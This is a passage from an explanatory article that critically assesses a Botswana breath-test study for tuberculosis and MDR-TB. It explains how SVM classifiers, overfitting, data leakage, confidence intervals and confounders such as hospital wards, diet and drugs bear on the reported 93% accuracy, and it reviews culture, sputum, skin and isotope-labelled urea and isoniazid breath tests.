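0.32 × A + 0.24 × B − 1.8 = 0

The length of w is 0.4, so the margin is 2/0.4 = 5. The new patient scores 0.20, which counts as TB but is inside the margin, where there were no training samples.

Persons 1 and 4 are the support vectors, the samples that determine the boundary. Moving or removing the other four wouldn't change it, as long as any that moved stayed out of the margin. The weights combine only the support vectors' features, here 0.08 times person 1's minus 0.08 times person 4's.

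Suppose a seventh person joins the training set, an unusual healthy volunteer with a height of 4 for both peaks. The old line puts this volunteer on the TB side with a score of 0.44. A hard-margin SVM allows no training errors, so it has to move the line to A + B − 9 = 0. The margin shrinks from 5 to 1.4, and the new patient's score changes from 0.20 to −2, which changes that patient's diagnosis from TB to a confident "healthy".

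A soft-margin SVM can accept some errors at a price. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of the shortfalls)

where a shortfall is the amount by which a sample misses its required score, and C is a penalty that the researcher sets. Under the old line, the seventh person scores 0.44 instead of −1, a shortfall of 1.44, so the total cost is 0.08 + 1.44C. The new line has no shortfalls but costs 1 because its weights are larger. The old line is the cheaper of the two if C is below about 0.64. (For a given C, the best line of all may lie somewhere between them.) A small C gives a wide margin that tolerates odd samples, and a large C makes the SVM fit every sample. Physics World did not report the value the team used.

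A single SVM separates only two groups, so separating three takes several SVMs. One method is to train an SVM for each group against the other two and pick the group with the highest score. Another is to train one for each pair of groups and take a vote. Both methods use three SVMs here, and Physics World did not report which one the team chose.

### Separating 87 samples with 1,867 features

There are eight ways to label three points on a sheet of paper "TB" or "healthy". If the points do not all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the two labels in every case. This is not always possible with four points, for example when two opposite corners of a square are labelled "TB" and the other two "healthy".

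The same rule holds in more dimensions. With d features, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of d + 1 samples, provided that no three samples lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on. For 87 samples, 86 features are enough, and the Botswana team had 1,867. A linear SVM could therefore have separated their samples perfectly even if the diagnoses had been assigned by coin toss.

A classifier can usually separate 87 samples with fewer than 86 features. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, cite Thomas Cover's theorem that separation becomes very likely once there are more than half as many features as samples. Cover's formula gives the exact share of possible labellings that a hyperplane can separate, which for 87 samples is 54% with 43 features and about 95% with 50.

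A perfect score on the training samples is therefore no evidence that breath contains information about TB. Physics World did not report whether the 93% came from samples outside the training set, but it probably did, because a linear SVM with this many features gets all its training samples right unless C is very small.

A classifier that does much better than guessing has found a real pattern in the data. With the group sizes of the 2025 study, a program that always answered "healthy" would be right 44% of the time, and 93% is far above that. But the pattern could come from TB, or from the identity of the people or the places where they gave their samples.

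### Does the SVM ignore noise?

Physics World explains the result by saying that the SVM relies on a few border samples. This fits the two-feature example, where only two of the six people were support vectors, but the proportion of support vectors rises as the number of features grows beyond the number of samples. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu proved in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) that with enough independent features, every training sample becomes a support vector, even if the labels have no relationship to the data. This happens because random samples in so many dimensions all end up at about the same distance from the boundary.

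Ardeshir and colleagues put the threshold at about 2n ln n features for n samples. They proved this for independent, normally distributed features with equal variance, and found the same threshold in experiments with many other distributions. For 87 samples, the threshold is about 777 features, well below 1,867.

Breath features are correlated, however, because one broad peak can produce several neighbouring features and compounds from the same source rise and fall together. Hsu and colleagues account for this with an effective number of features, which is small if a few directions in the data hold most of the variance. The Botswana group's 2025 data had 1,397 features, but two principal components held 90% of the variance. The effective number is therefore at most about 2.5 by one of Hsu and colleagues' measures and 2.2 by the other.

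In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples with 32 samples, the two measures were 3.2 and 2.2, and 18 samples were support vectors. In another, the measures were 108 and 22, and all 32 samples were support vectors. Their features were sine and cosine waves, so the comparison with breath is rough, but it suggests that at least half of the Botswana samples were support vectors. If the team rescaled the features to equal variance, as researchers often do before training an SVM, perhaps nearly all of them were. The team could check this by counting the support vectors in the trained classifier.

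The number of support vectors matters because it limits the error rate in leave-one-out testing, which removes each sample in turn, trains on the rest, and classifies the removed sample. Removing a sample that is not a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged and the sample on the correct side, so only support vectors can be misclassified. Ten support vectors among 87 samples would limit the error rate to about 11%, but with 87 support vectors the limit is 100%.

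Researchers disagree about how bad a sign this is. When most of the training samples are support vectors, they all have scores of almost exactly 1 or −1, an effect called data piling. *Random Forest Kernel for High-Dimension Low Sample Size Classification* (2023) describes it as a problem specific to data with few samples and many features. *Population-Guided Large Margin Classifier for High-Dimension Low-Sample-Size Problems* (2019) treats it as a symptom of severe overfitting. But Hsu and colleagues point to mathematical results showing that an SVM can classify new samples well even when every training sample is a support vector. Data piling therefore removes one reason to trust the 93% accuracy, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

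Having few support vectors would not keep noise out of the classifier, because support vectors are as noisy as the other samples. If one has a random blip at 22 minutes, the blip becomes part of the weight vector w. Noise cancels out better when a classifier averages many samples than when it depends on a few.

Physics World's explanation is still partly true. Noise spread thinly over many features does little harm, because the noise in a new sample has almost no correlation with the noise in the training samples, and the small errors cancel in the sum w·x. Noise that affects many features together is more harmful. In *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, Nakayama (2026) found that when a few directions hold a large share of the variance and the number of samples is fixed, the SVM's error rate does not fall to zero however many features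 are added. These directions do harm even when they are unrelated to the difference between the groups.

Nakayama analyzes the simplest case, with one training sample from each of two groups. Suppose the squared distance between the group averages equals the total variance within a group. If no single direction dominates the variance, the error rate approaches zero as the number of features grows. Nakayama's formula gives an average error rate of about 18% if half of the variance lies in one irrelevant direction, and about 27% if nine-tenths does. Real training sets are larger, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't indicate its likely size in the breath data.

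A GC-MS study could easily produce such a direction. If a researcher leaves the coated fibre in one bag for longer than in another, most of the peaks grow together. The air in a room or a meal the night before could also change dozens of peaks. In the 2025 data, the dominant directions partly separated the groups, so they were not just irrelevant noise, but they may have contained some. Adding features would not solve this, and Nakayama shows that estimating and removing the noisy direction becomes reliable only as the number of samples grows.

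The SVM is also vulnerable to single outliers. Nakayama (2026), in *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, simulated two groups of ten samples with 20,000 features each and added one outlier to one of the groups. Depending on where the outlier lay, the SVM misclassified anywhere from none to all of the new samples from the other group. Outliers far from both groups did almost no harm, while those near the midpoint between the groups, like the seventh person in the example above, did the most. Nakayama expects a soft margin to limit the damage, because C caps how much any one sample can contribute to the weights. The SVM's protection against noise therefore depends on choosing a suitable C and having enough people.

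### How precise the 93% is

If the 93% covers all 87 samples, the classifier got 81 right. Another 87 samples from the same population would probably give a slightly different accuracy. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The simplest method uses the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of samples. Here the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and going about two standard errors either way gives 88% to 98%. That method is unreliable for proportions near 100%. Wilson's method, which corrects for this, gives about 86% to 97%.

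The interval is wider if the team held back only some of the samples for testing. A common choice is 30%, which would be 27 samples here, and 25 correct answers out of 27 would round to 93%. The interval would then be about 77% to 98%, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 23%, a range wide enough to matter to a clinic. A single hold-out of 20% or 25% could not have produced 93%, because with so few test samples each error changes the accuracy by several percentage points, but an average over several splits could.

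The estimates for each group are even less precise. If about 23 of the samples came from MDR-TB patients and the classifier recognised 21 of them, its sensitivity for MDR-TB would be 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%.

All these calculations assume that the samples are independent, meaning that an error on one sample makes an error on another no more likely. Two samples from the same person break this assumption. If a patient's breath is unusual on Monday, it will probably be unusual on Tuesday, and the classifier will tend to get both samples right or both wrong. Statisticians estimate the effective number of samples as

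n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of samples per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. At ρ = 0 every sample counts in full. At ρ = 1 the repeats add nothing and the effective number is the number of people.

Suppose the 87 samples came from 29 people who gave three each. In the worst case, 93% accuracy would mean 27 of 29 people classified correctly, with an interval of about 78% to 98%. With about two samples per person, as in 2025, the worst case would be 42 of 45 people, with an interval of 82% to 98%. The same adjustment applies to a 27-sample test set, which might contain only 15 or 20 people.

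### Data leakage between samples from one person

Repeated samples from the same person can also inflate the accuracy. If a researcher splits samples at random between training and testing, some of a person's samples can end up in each set. The classifier is then tested on people whose other samples were used to train it. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test samples reaches the classifier during training.

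Suppose again that 29 people gave three samples each and the researchers dealt the 87 samples at random into five folds for cross-validation. A test sample avoids leakage only if the person's other two samples fall in the same fold, which has a probability of about 3%. The other 97% of test samples would have at least one sample from the same person in the training set. With two samples per person, about 81% of test samples would have this problem.

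Breath varies from person to person in fairly stable ways, and researchers have even tried using it to identify people. If breath identified every person perfectly but carried no trace of TB, a classifier could still match a test sample to a training sample from the same person and copy the diagnosis. It would be right about 98% of the time with three samples per person and nearly 90% of the time with two, but it would do no better than guessing on anyone new.

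Such matches would affect the k-nearest neighbours method most directly, but they can affect an SVM too. An SVM's weights are a combination of training samples, so a new sample's score depends on how closely it resembles each of them. A strong resemblance to one MDR-TB patient's earlier sample raises the score for MDR-TB. The real effect would be smaller than in the extreme case, since breath changes from day to day. Physics World did not report whether the team kept each person's samples together when splitting the data.

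The remedy is to split the data by person, so that all the samples from one participant go into the same fold. Standard software can do this, though the apparent accuracy will drop somewhat. If the Botswana team split their samples at random, they could repeat the analysis by person within minutes and publish both results.

Leakage can also occur when researchers use the test samples to make choices. The team tried four classifiers and reported the best. If they compared all four on the test samples, the best score would be partly luck. For example, if each classifier had a true accuracy of 88% and they made their errors independently, the best of the four would score about 94% on average on 27 test samples. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, so the actual gain would be smaller, but it would still come from selection rather than from a better classifier. Using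 the test samples to choose C or the 10-to-30-minute window would have the same effect.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by putting one cross-validation inside another. With 45 people, a researcher would set aside nine and use only the other 36 to make every choice. The researcher would divide those 36 into folds, compare the four classifiers and several values of C, train the winning combination on all 36 and test it once on the nine. Repeating this for each set of nine estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, including the choice of classifier and C. Any other step that learns from the data, such as rescaling features by their average, also has to use only the training data in each split.

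A third check is label permutation. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses at random, reruns the entire analysis and records the accuracy, perhaps 1,000 times. If the procedure is sound, the shuffled runs should be about as accurate as guessing. If none of 1,000 shuffles reaches 93%, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about 1 in 1,000.

When a study has several samples from each person, the researcher has to shuffle the diagnoses between people, not between samples, so that all of a person's samples keep the same label. An analysis that leaks, by training on some of a person's samples and testing on others, will then score well even with false diagnoses, and the researcher can see that something is wrong. Shuffling between samples would give one person's samples different labels. The leaking analysis would then score poorly on the shuffled data, and the real result would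 look impressive even if it came from leakage.

None of these methods can show that the classifier has detected TB. If all the MDR-TB patients, and nobody else, had breathed hospital ward air, a classifier that recognised ward air would pass all these tests.

### Differences between the groups other than disease

The 2025 study shows how this could happen. Its ordinary TB patients were outpatients, while its MDR-TB patients were in hospital isolation wards. Mpolokang and colleagues report that the hospital patients also had controlled diets and did little physical activity. Physics World did not describe the recruitment for the 2026 study, so the 93% result could have the same problems unless the journal paper gives grounds for ruling them out, such as how the team recruited patients.

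The ward is the hardest confounder to correct for. Statisticians can often adjust for a confounder by comparing similar people, for example older patients with older controls. But this works only if the confounder varies within the groups. In the 2025 study, all 11 people with MDR-TB lived on a ward and nobody else did, so no analysis of those data can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the ward.

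A less obvious difference is how far the samples travelled. The team analysed every sample on the day of collection at its laboratory in Palapye. The outpatients lived there or in nearby Serowe, but the bags from the wards in Gaborone and Francistown had a much longer journey. Compounds slowly leak out of Tedlar bags and stick to their walls, and the bags release compounds of their own, so time in the bag could leave a pattern in the chromatogram. Cold storage slows these changes but does not stop them.

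Diet can affect the comparison even though the participants had not eaten that morning. Some food compounds stay in the body overnight. What people eat over weeks also changes their gut bacteria, which release volatile compounds that reach the breath through the blood. Breath samples from patients who all ate from one hospital kitchen would probably be more alike than samples from outpatients who cooked for themselves.

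A model could separate all three groups by the effects of their drugs alone, without detecting the disease. Patients with ordinary TB normally take isoniazid and rifampicin, MDR-TB patients take other drugs, and healthy volunteers take neither. Collecting breath before the morning dose reduces the amount of drug in the body, but not the effect of weeks of treatment on the liver or gut bacteria.

There is some evidence that treatment matters less than this suggests. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A cross-sectional study*, tested a breath method for TB of the lungs in Shenzhen, China, and found that age, sex and TB treatment had no significant effect on how well it detected the disease. This makes it less likely that breath tests for TB in general are only detecting medicines. It is weaker evidence about the Botswana study, which used a different classifier and also had to distinguish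 patients on two sets of drugs. A classifier could detect TB equally well in treated and untreated patients and still use the drugs to tell MDR-TB from ordinary TB.

The team did not test the 2025 controls for TB, but this is probably a smaller problem for the accuracy figure. Even where TB is common, usually fewer than one in 100 adults without symptoms has the active disease, so probably none of the 18 controls had it. If one did, the wrong label would more likely lower the measured accuracy than raise it. The more serious weakness is that the controls were healthy, which probably made them easier to distinguish from TB patients than people with another lung disease would be.

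QUADAS-2, the usual checklist for reviewing studies of test accuracy, covers how a study selected its patients, how it carried out the new test, how it established the true diagnosis, and whether everyone went through the same steps. The 2025 recruitment would raise concern on at least three of these four points. It used a case-control design, in which researchers recruit known patients and healthy people separately. The controls had no reference test, and the two patient groups had different ones.

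PROBAST, a similar checklist for prediction models, also covers the statistical analysis, including whether the study had enough participants for the number of features and whether the researchers accounted for overfitting. Its guidance recommends at least 100 people with the disease for a study that tests a finished model, and the 2025 study had 23. Both checklists assess the risk of bias, not its size, so a poor rating would not mean that the true accuracy is low.

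The best way to remove the confounding is to recruit everyone with a suspicious cough at the same clinics, collect their breath samples before anyone knows the diagnosis or starts treatment, and then test every participant by culture. But this study would need many participants, because most people with a cough do not have TB and most people with TB do not have MDR-TB.

The 11 MDR-TB patients from 2025 were in hospitals in Gaborone and Francistown, and the 12 ordinary TB patients attended clinics in Palapye and Serowe. Using the samples they already have, the researchers could train the same SVM to distinguish the two locations within each group, splitting the data by person. With so few people, only a strong effect would show up. But if the SVM could tell where samples from patients with the same disease were collected, the original classifier could have used the same kind of information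 to reach 93%.

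## Whether the compounds come from the infection

A classifier could pass every statistical check without showing where the compounds it uses came from. The simplest way to find out is to grow the bacterium on its own, with no patient, ward or medicine, and analyse the air above it.

### Bacteria without a patient

For *The volatiles of pathogenic and nonpathogenic mycobacteria and related bacteria* (2012), Thorben Nawrath and colleagues grew five strains of *M. tuberculosis* on plates of nutrient jelly. They drew the air above each plate through five milligrams of charcoal for 24 hours, washed the trapped compounds out with a solvent and analysed them by GC-MS. They also ran plates that held nutrients but no bacteria. These controls were needed because most of the peaks came from the nutrients.

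The bacteria released 20 compounds, and the team could name 17 of them. Of the 17, eleven contain a benzene ring, usually with an oxygen-containing group attached, as in methyl benzoate, and none is an alkane. The Botswana group proposed eight compounds as markers. Four of them are alkanes, and none of the eight is on Nawrath's list.

Mycobacteria can produce alkanes under other conditions. In *Comparative analysis of volatile organic compounds*, Küntzel, Oertel and colleagues (2018) grew 13 species on a medium made with egg yolk and found raised pentane levels in the air above all 11 species that grew well. They did not test *M. tuberculosis*, but they found more pentane, hexane, heptane, octane and nonane above *M. bovis*, a close relative that causes TB in cattle and sometimes in people, than above the medium alone. Pentane is a poor sign of TB in particular because so many species release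 it, as do the patient's own damaged cells.

The lists of compounds from different culture studies barely overlap. Nawrath's and Küntzel's teams both tested *M. smegmatis*, a mostly harmless species, and hexanol was the only compound they both found. The overlap with breath is also small. Of the 130 compounds that Phillips and colleagues found in cultures of *M. tuberculosis*, *Breath Tests in Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* names two that they also found in breath, 1-methylnaphthalene and 1,4-dimethylcyclohexane. Comparing classes of compound overstates the agreement. For example, both culture and breath studies report benzene derivatives, but that term covers toluene from petrol as well as methyl benzoate from bacteria.

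Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. A charcoal trap that collects for a whole day picks up traces that a coated fibre exposed for a few minutes misses, and each material holds some compounds better than others. The bacteria also give off different compounds depending on their food, age and temperature. In Nawrath's experiment, most compounds appeared on solid plates only after about 18 days, while one strain in a liquid medium produced its widest range of compounds on day six. Phenol and camphor appeared only in liquid. Küntzel and colleagues grew *M. marinum* at 30 °C and at 37 °C and got two clearly different profiles.

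The lung differs more from these cultures than they differ from each other. In the lung, the bacteria live partly inside immune cells, and whatever they release may dissolve in blood or change chemically before it reaches the air. It is also heavily diluted, since an adult breathes out roughly 10,000 litres a day. *Breath Analysis in Disease Diagnosis*, a review, suggests that because *M. tuberculosis* grows so slowly, its compounds may be too scarce in breath for instruments that measure in real time. So a compound missing from a culture may still be related to TB, and finding one there shows only that the bacterium could be its source in breath.

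An experiment on macaques connects the two kinds of evidence. According to *Identification of Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, researchers picked out compounds from cultures and then looked for them in the breath of infected and uninfected animals. They detected 37, which together separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.87. The best 38 compounds of any origin reached 0.98, but that score is partly due to chance because they were chosen for how well they separated these same animals, whereas the 37 were chosen from the cultures. This is some of the best evidence that bacterial compounds reach the breath, though it was a pilot study and the animals carried the same strain that the researchers had cultured.

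### Methyl nicotinate

Of the compounds found in cultures, methyl nicotinate has the strongest case for being specific to tuberculosis bacteria. It is closely related to nicotinic acid (vitamin B3), which *M. tuberculosis* makes in such excess that laboratories long used it to identify the species. Syhre and Chambers proposed methyl nicotinate in 2008 as one of four compounds that *M. tuberculosis* and *M. bovis* release and other mycobacteria do not.

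Nawrath and colleagues largely confirmed this. On solid plates, they found methyl nicotinate in 16 of 17 analyses of four *M. tuberculosis* strains, and the exception was a culture only four days old. They did not find it in a single culture of the fifth strain, a weakened laboratory strain, or in any of seven other mycobacterial species. They did find methyl phenylacetate, one of the other three compounds, in two of those species. In a liquid broth, however, they found methyl nicotinate in only two of eight analyses of *M. tuberculosis*, and the broth itself contained traces of it. They did not find it in a second liquid medium.

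The evidence from patients is weaker. Syhre's group later reported nicotinic acid in the breath of people with TB, after excluding smokers. Excluding them was sensible because nicotinic acid is chemically close to nicotine, but many TB patients smoke. Nicotinic acid is also a form of vitamin B3, which everyone has in their blood, so a test would have to depend on the amount. Researchers have still built a sensor for methyl nicotinate.

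The Botswana group did not list methyl nicotinate among its eight candidates, although its instrument should be able to detect the compound. On the column that Nawrath's team used, methyl nicotinate comes out after decane and before tridecane. If the Botswana column behaves similarly, the compound would come out in the 10-to-30-minute window where the most useful signals were. The group could search its stored chromatograms for it without collecting new breath samples.

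### Sputum

Sputum comes straight from the diseased part of the lung, so its vapours are less diluted than breath and contain less of whatever the patient has just inhaled. *Investigation of sputum volatiles to classify active tuberculosis* (Ochoa, Browse and Hill, 2026) reports that trained rats at the organisation APOPO detected tuberculosis from sputum with 87% sensitivity and 88% specificity, over 16 years and 53,181 samples. Rats can also detect laboratory cultures, mostly at the age when Nawrath's plates released the most compounds. They therefore respond at least partly to the bacterium itself.

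To find out which compounds matter, Ochoa and colleagues analysed stored sputum from 100 South Africans, 50 with TB and 50 with similar symptoms but negative smear, culture and Xpert tests. Forty of the controls also had a positive blood test for TB infection, so the classifier mostly had to distinguish active TB from latent infection combined with some other illness.

With 14 features, the model reached a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 86% and an AUC of 0.92 in cross-validation. The researchers had chosen those features using all 100 samples, which is a form of data leakage. When they repeated the selection separately within each of ten folds, the AUC stayed between 0.88 and 0.94, so the leakage had not created the result.

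But the chosen compounds varied from round to round. The ten rounds selected 51 different features in total. Only 14 appeared in at least six rounds, and only five of those 14 were in the original set. TB seems to change the smell of sputum in many correlated ways, so that several different short lists of compounds work about equally well. This may be one reason why breath studies with a few dozen patients keep proposing different markers.

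The two compounds that rose most in TB sputum were 3-methylbutanal and benzeneacetaldehyde. Ochoa and colleagues write that 3-methylbutanal is the only one of their 14 compounds that others had reported in both TB cultures and the breath of TB patients. They count benzeneacetaldehyde as new, but Nawrath's team had already found it in one culture of *M. tuberculosis* under its other name, phenylacetaldehyde.

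The link between 3-methylbutanal and the bacterium is still uncertain, because in Küntzel's experiment its level fell above cultures of every species that grew well. The egg-yolk medium already contained some, and the bacteria apparently used it up. Küntzel and colleagues saw aldehydes rise early in growth before they fell, which might reconcile the two results. The 3-methylbutanal in sputum may instead come from inflamed tissue or other bacteria.

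Some of the differences may come from diet or sample storage rather than the lungs. Hex-3-en-1-ol, which contributes to the smell of leaves and fruit, was in 86% of control samples and 68% of TB samples. TB patients often lose their appetite, so this difference may reflect what people had eaten. Ochoa and colleagues recommend that future studies record diet, smoking, diabetes and medicines. The samples came from four collections between 2017 and 2021, so storage time could also be a confounder if some collections supplied mostly patients and others mostly controls.

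### Skin and the air in the room

Volatile compounds in the blood escape through the skin as well as the lungs. Rotem Vishinkin and colleagues, in *Profiles of Volatile Biomarkers Detect Tuberculosis from Skin*, taped a small pouch of absorbent polymer to each participant's arm for an hour, under aluminium foil. An identical pouch lay open on the table nearby and sampled the room. These are the average levels, in parts per billion, of three compounds that were higher in TB patients:

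| Compound and site | TB patients | People without TB | Room air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene, South Africa | 333 | 221 | 246 |
| Toluene, India | 539 | 394 | 353 |
| Acetic acid, South Africa | 936 | 723 | 432 |
| 2-Ethyl-1-hexanol, South Africa | 48 | 36 | 17 |

Even people without TB had much more acetic acid on their skin than the room samples contained, so most of it must have come from the body or from something on the skin. Toluene levels in people without TB were close to the room's, and only the patients' levels were clearly higher. The room air during that hour therefore cannot account for all the toluene on the patients' skin.

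The toluene could still have come from air the participants had breathed earlier. The body gives off inhaled toluene for hours, and the researchers barred smoking only for the half hour before the test. Vishinkin and colleagues consider confounding implausible because patients and controls lived in the same areas, but neighbours can have very different jobs and habits. The room samples would also be more useful if each person's room level were subtracted from their breath result, but the published averages combine all the rooms at a site.

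The researchers propose that toluene is involved in the bacterium's metabolism. But according to the work they cite, *M. tuberculosis* breaks toluene down, which would lower the level in breath. If the effect is real, a more likely explanation is that illness slows the liver enzymes that normally remove toluene. Raised toluene would then be a sign of illness that other diseases might also cause.

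Toluene was the only compound that differed significantly between patients and others at both sites. Acetic acid and 2-ethyl-1-hexanol were also present in the Indian samples but did not separate the groups there. Octanoic acid, one of the Indian findings, was highest in room air and lowest on TB patients, as one would expect of a substance from paint or cleaning products. It might reflect the rooms and have very little to do with the disease.

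A smaller skin study shows how a contaminant can look like a confirmed marker. *Detection of tuberculosis-associated compounds from human skin by GCxGC-TOFMS* (Makhubela, Rohwer and Naude, 2023) used silicone rubber bands to collect compounds from 15 people with TB and 23 without. It found 27 compounds that other studies had linked to TB in other types of sample. One of the two most useful for telling the groups apart was 1,1,3-trimethyl-3-phenylindane, a large molecule made of an indane and a benzene ring.

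Phillips and colleagues had found the same compound in breath, but its level was higher in hospital patients than in healthy people whether or not the patients' sputum grew TB. The compound is a by-product of alpha-methylstyrene, an ingredient of some plastics, so hospital tubing or packaging is at least as plausible a source as the bacterium. In the same study, breath separated hospital patients from healthy controls perfectly even though 19 of the 42 patients had negative TB cultures, so being ill in hospital was enough to change a person's breath.

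### Patients before and during treatment

Comparing breath samples from the same patient over time removes the need to find a matching control. Age, sex, genes, HIV status and most long-standing habits stay the same. If a compound comes from the infection, its level should change as treatment kills the bacteria.

In *Diagnosis of pulmonary tuberculosis and assessment of treatment response* (2017), Zetola, Modongo and colleagues tested the breath of 51 TB patients in Botswana on the day they started treatment and again on days 2, 7, 14 and 30. Their electronic nose had eight quartz crystals with different coatings. When molecules stick to a coating, the crystal becomes slightly heavier and vibrates more slowly.

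Before treatment, the device recognised 48 of the 51 patients and cleared 18 of the 20 healthy controls, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90%. TB drugs cannot explain this result, because the patients had not yet taken any. HIV might explain part of it, since 31 of the patients had HIV and none of the controls did. But the device missed only three patients, so it recognised at least 17 of the 20 without HIV.

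The breath signals changed as treatment went on, and changed more in patients without HIV. Given this difference, the compounds could come from the bacteria, because people with advanced HIV often have fewer bacteria in their sputum, or from the immune response to the infection, because HIV weakens it.

A patient's breath measurements may change in that month for reasons other than the infection clearing. The drugs reach the blood on the first day. Rifampicin speeds up liver enzymes that break down many other compounds, and it kills some gut bacteria. As patients recover, their fever drops, they eat more, and they may leave hospital or start smoking again. The sensors may also drift.

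A change by day 2 is too early to come from regained weight, but could come from either the drugs or the death of bacteria. Two other groups of people would help tell these two causes apart. People who take isoniazid to prevent latent infection from becoming active get the drug without having the disease, so any change in their breath comes from the drug. Patients whose bacteria turn out to be resistant take the drugs for a while without getting better. If their breath stayed the same while other patients' breath changed, the change would probably come from the treatment working.

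A group from Shenzhen reported a similar result at a conference in Copenhagen in November 2025. The researchers used a special mask to collect breath from about 60 TB patients in South Africa and machine learning to follow chemical changes during treatment, according to the SciDev.Net news article *AI tools poised to transform global TB detection* (2025). Liang Fu, a TB specialist in the group, said the test could make it safer to shorten treatment by showing early that a patient was doing well. SciDev.Net did not report accuracy figures or which compounds changed, so the claim is hard to assess.

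It also has to be reconciled with the 2023 Shenzhen study, in which treatment had no significant effect on how well a breath test detected TB. Both findings could be true if the test detected TB from compounds that persist through treatment, while other compounds change with it. The persistent compounds might come from lasting lung damage, or from a difference between patients and controls that is unrelated to TB.

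### Giving the patient a labelled compound

All these studies look for compounds that are already in the breath. Another method is to give the patient a substance that contains a rare isotope and that only bacteria can break down, then look for the isotope in the breath. Food, ward air and cleaning products might add carbon dioxide or nitrogen to a sample, but hardly any of the isotope.

Doctors already use urea in this way to diagnose *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Human cells have no urease, the enzyme that splits urea, but *H. pylori* does, and so does *M. tuberculosis*:

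urea + water → carbon dioxide + 2 ammonia

If the carbon in the urea is carbon-13, so is the carbon in the carbon dioxide. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so the test measures the excess over that background:

δ = (R of the sample / R of a standard − 1) × 1,000

where R is the ratio of carbon-13 to ordinary carbon-12. An increase of 4 in δ, for example, means about four or five extra labelled molecules in every 100,000 molecules of carbon dioxide.

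Jassal, Nedeltchev and colleagues (2010), in *13[C]-Urea Breath Test as a Novel Point-of-Care Biomarker for Tuberculosis*, tested the idea on six rabbits. They put labelled urea into the animals' lungs before infection, again six to nine weeks after infection, and in some cases during and after two weeks of isoniazid. Before infection, δ rose by 0.1 to 0.2 a minute. After infection, it rose faster in every rabbit they could evaluate, and the rise slowed in all four they tested during or soon after treatment.

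This is strong evidence of cause, because the researchers introduced the infection themselves and each rabbit served as its own control. It is less clear whether the signal measures the number of bacteria. In laboratory cultures, the signal rose in proportion to their number over a more than hundredfold range. But in one rabbit the signal rose again after treatment, and the researchers could not grow any bacteria from the rabbit's lungs when it died.

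The method's main weakness is that other microbes also make urease, as the signal before infection shows. Bishai and Timmins (2019), in *Potential for breath test diagnosis of urease positive pathogens in lung infections*, list among them the causes of several kinds of pneumonia and of flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, illnesses that a clinic would want to distinguish from TB. About half the world's population also carries *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that makes urease. Jassal and colleagues suggest having patients inhale the labelled urea and drink ordinary urea, so that the stomach bacteria produce mostly unlabelled carbon dioxide.

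The best published result in people is 100% sensitivity and specificity, which is a reason for caution. It comes from *The Diagnostic Reliability of a Novel 13-Carbon Urea Breath Test* (Alfahdawi, Abdulateef and Eyada, 2025), in which 100 TB patients and 100 healthy people in Baghdad inhaled urea. The researchers chose the cut-off, an increase of 0.288, using the same 200 people. They also excluded patients who had HIV, chronic lung disease such as asthma, or urease-producing bacteria such as *H. pylori*, which removed most of the people likely to get a wrong result.

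Labelled urea can only add carbon-13 to the breath, yet the healthy group's readings fell by an average of 1.6, and one person's had fallen by 8.3 after 30 minutes. If ordinary measurement error is that large, readings should also have fallen in some patients with weak signals, but none did. A difference in how the team handled or stored the two groups' samples could produce this pattern.

Other human tests have been small or are hard to judge. *Startup develops quick breath test for TB based on UNM tech* (Robinson-Avila, 2016) reported that Avisa Pharma, a New Mexico company, tried inhaled urea on nearly three dozen people in South Africa in 2015. The company announced in *Avisa’s Biomarker Breath Test Detects Tuberculosis In South Africa Pilot Study* that it had detected TB in people with and without HIV in under ten minutes. NIAID, a US government institute, has also completed a study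 of urea taken by mouth, *Oral Urea Breath Testing for Diagnosis and Treatment Response in Pulmonary Tuberculosis*. Swallowed urea reaches any *H. pylori* in the stomach before it can reach the lungs.

The urea test could also mislead a doctor into thinking that treatment for drug-resistant TB is working. Rifampicin kills most *Helicobacter* as well as ordinary TB bacteria. In a patient with MDR-TB, the signal could therefore fall during treatment because the stomach bacteria had died, even if the TB bacteria survived.

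Other enzymes may be more specific. Maiga, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *In Vitro and In Vivo Studies*, developed a test based on an enzyme that turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide. For drug resistance, the most interesting test uses isoniazid itself. Isoniazid is harmless to the bacterium until a bacterial enzyme, KatG, activates it, as *Molecular Analysis of katG Encoding Catalase-Peroxidase from Clinical Isolate* explains. When activated, the drug loses a pair of nitrogen atoms, which can escape as nitrogen gas. Choi, Maiga and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid in vivo detection of isoniazid-sensitive Mycobacterium tuberculosis by breath test*, used isoniazid in which both atoms were heavy nitrogen-15. The gas then has a mass of 30 instead of the usual 28, so a mass spectrometer can distinguish it even though air is 78% nitrogen. In rabbits that inhaled the drug, the signal appeared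 within ten minutes, according to Daily Monitor's *New tuberculosis test developed*.

A positive result means the lungs contain living bacteria that can activate isoniazid, so the drug will probably work. A negative result could mean resistant TB or no TB, as BioSpectrum India noted, so the patient would need a second test to confirm the disease. Xpert MTB/RIF would complement the breath test well because it does not detect isoniazid resistance. In 2017, an estimated 9.5% of TB cases worldwide were resistant to isoniazid without being MDR-TB.

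Here the link between the gas and resistance follows from how the drug works, whereas no one has shown how resistance would produce the marker that the Botswana group proposed for MDR-TB. The test would still miss some resistance, because certain mutations leave KatG intact and protect InhA, the enzyme that isoniazid blocks once activated. Bacteria with these mutations would release the labelled nitrogen and appear treatable, although the drug works less well against them.

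## Mass spectrometry studies of patients

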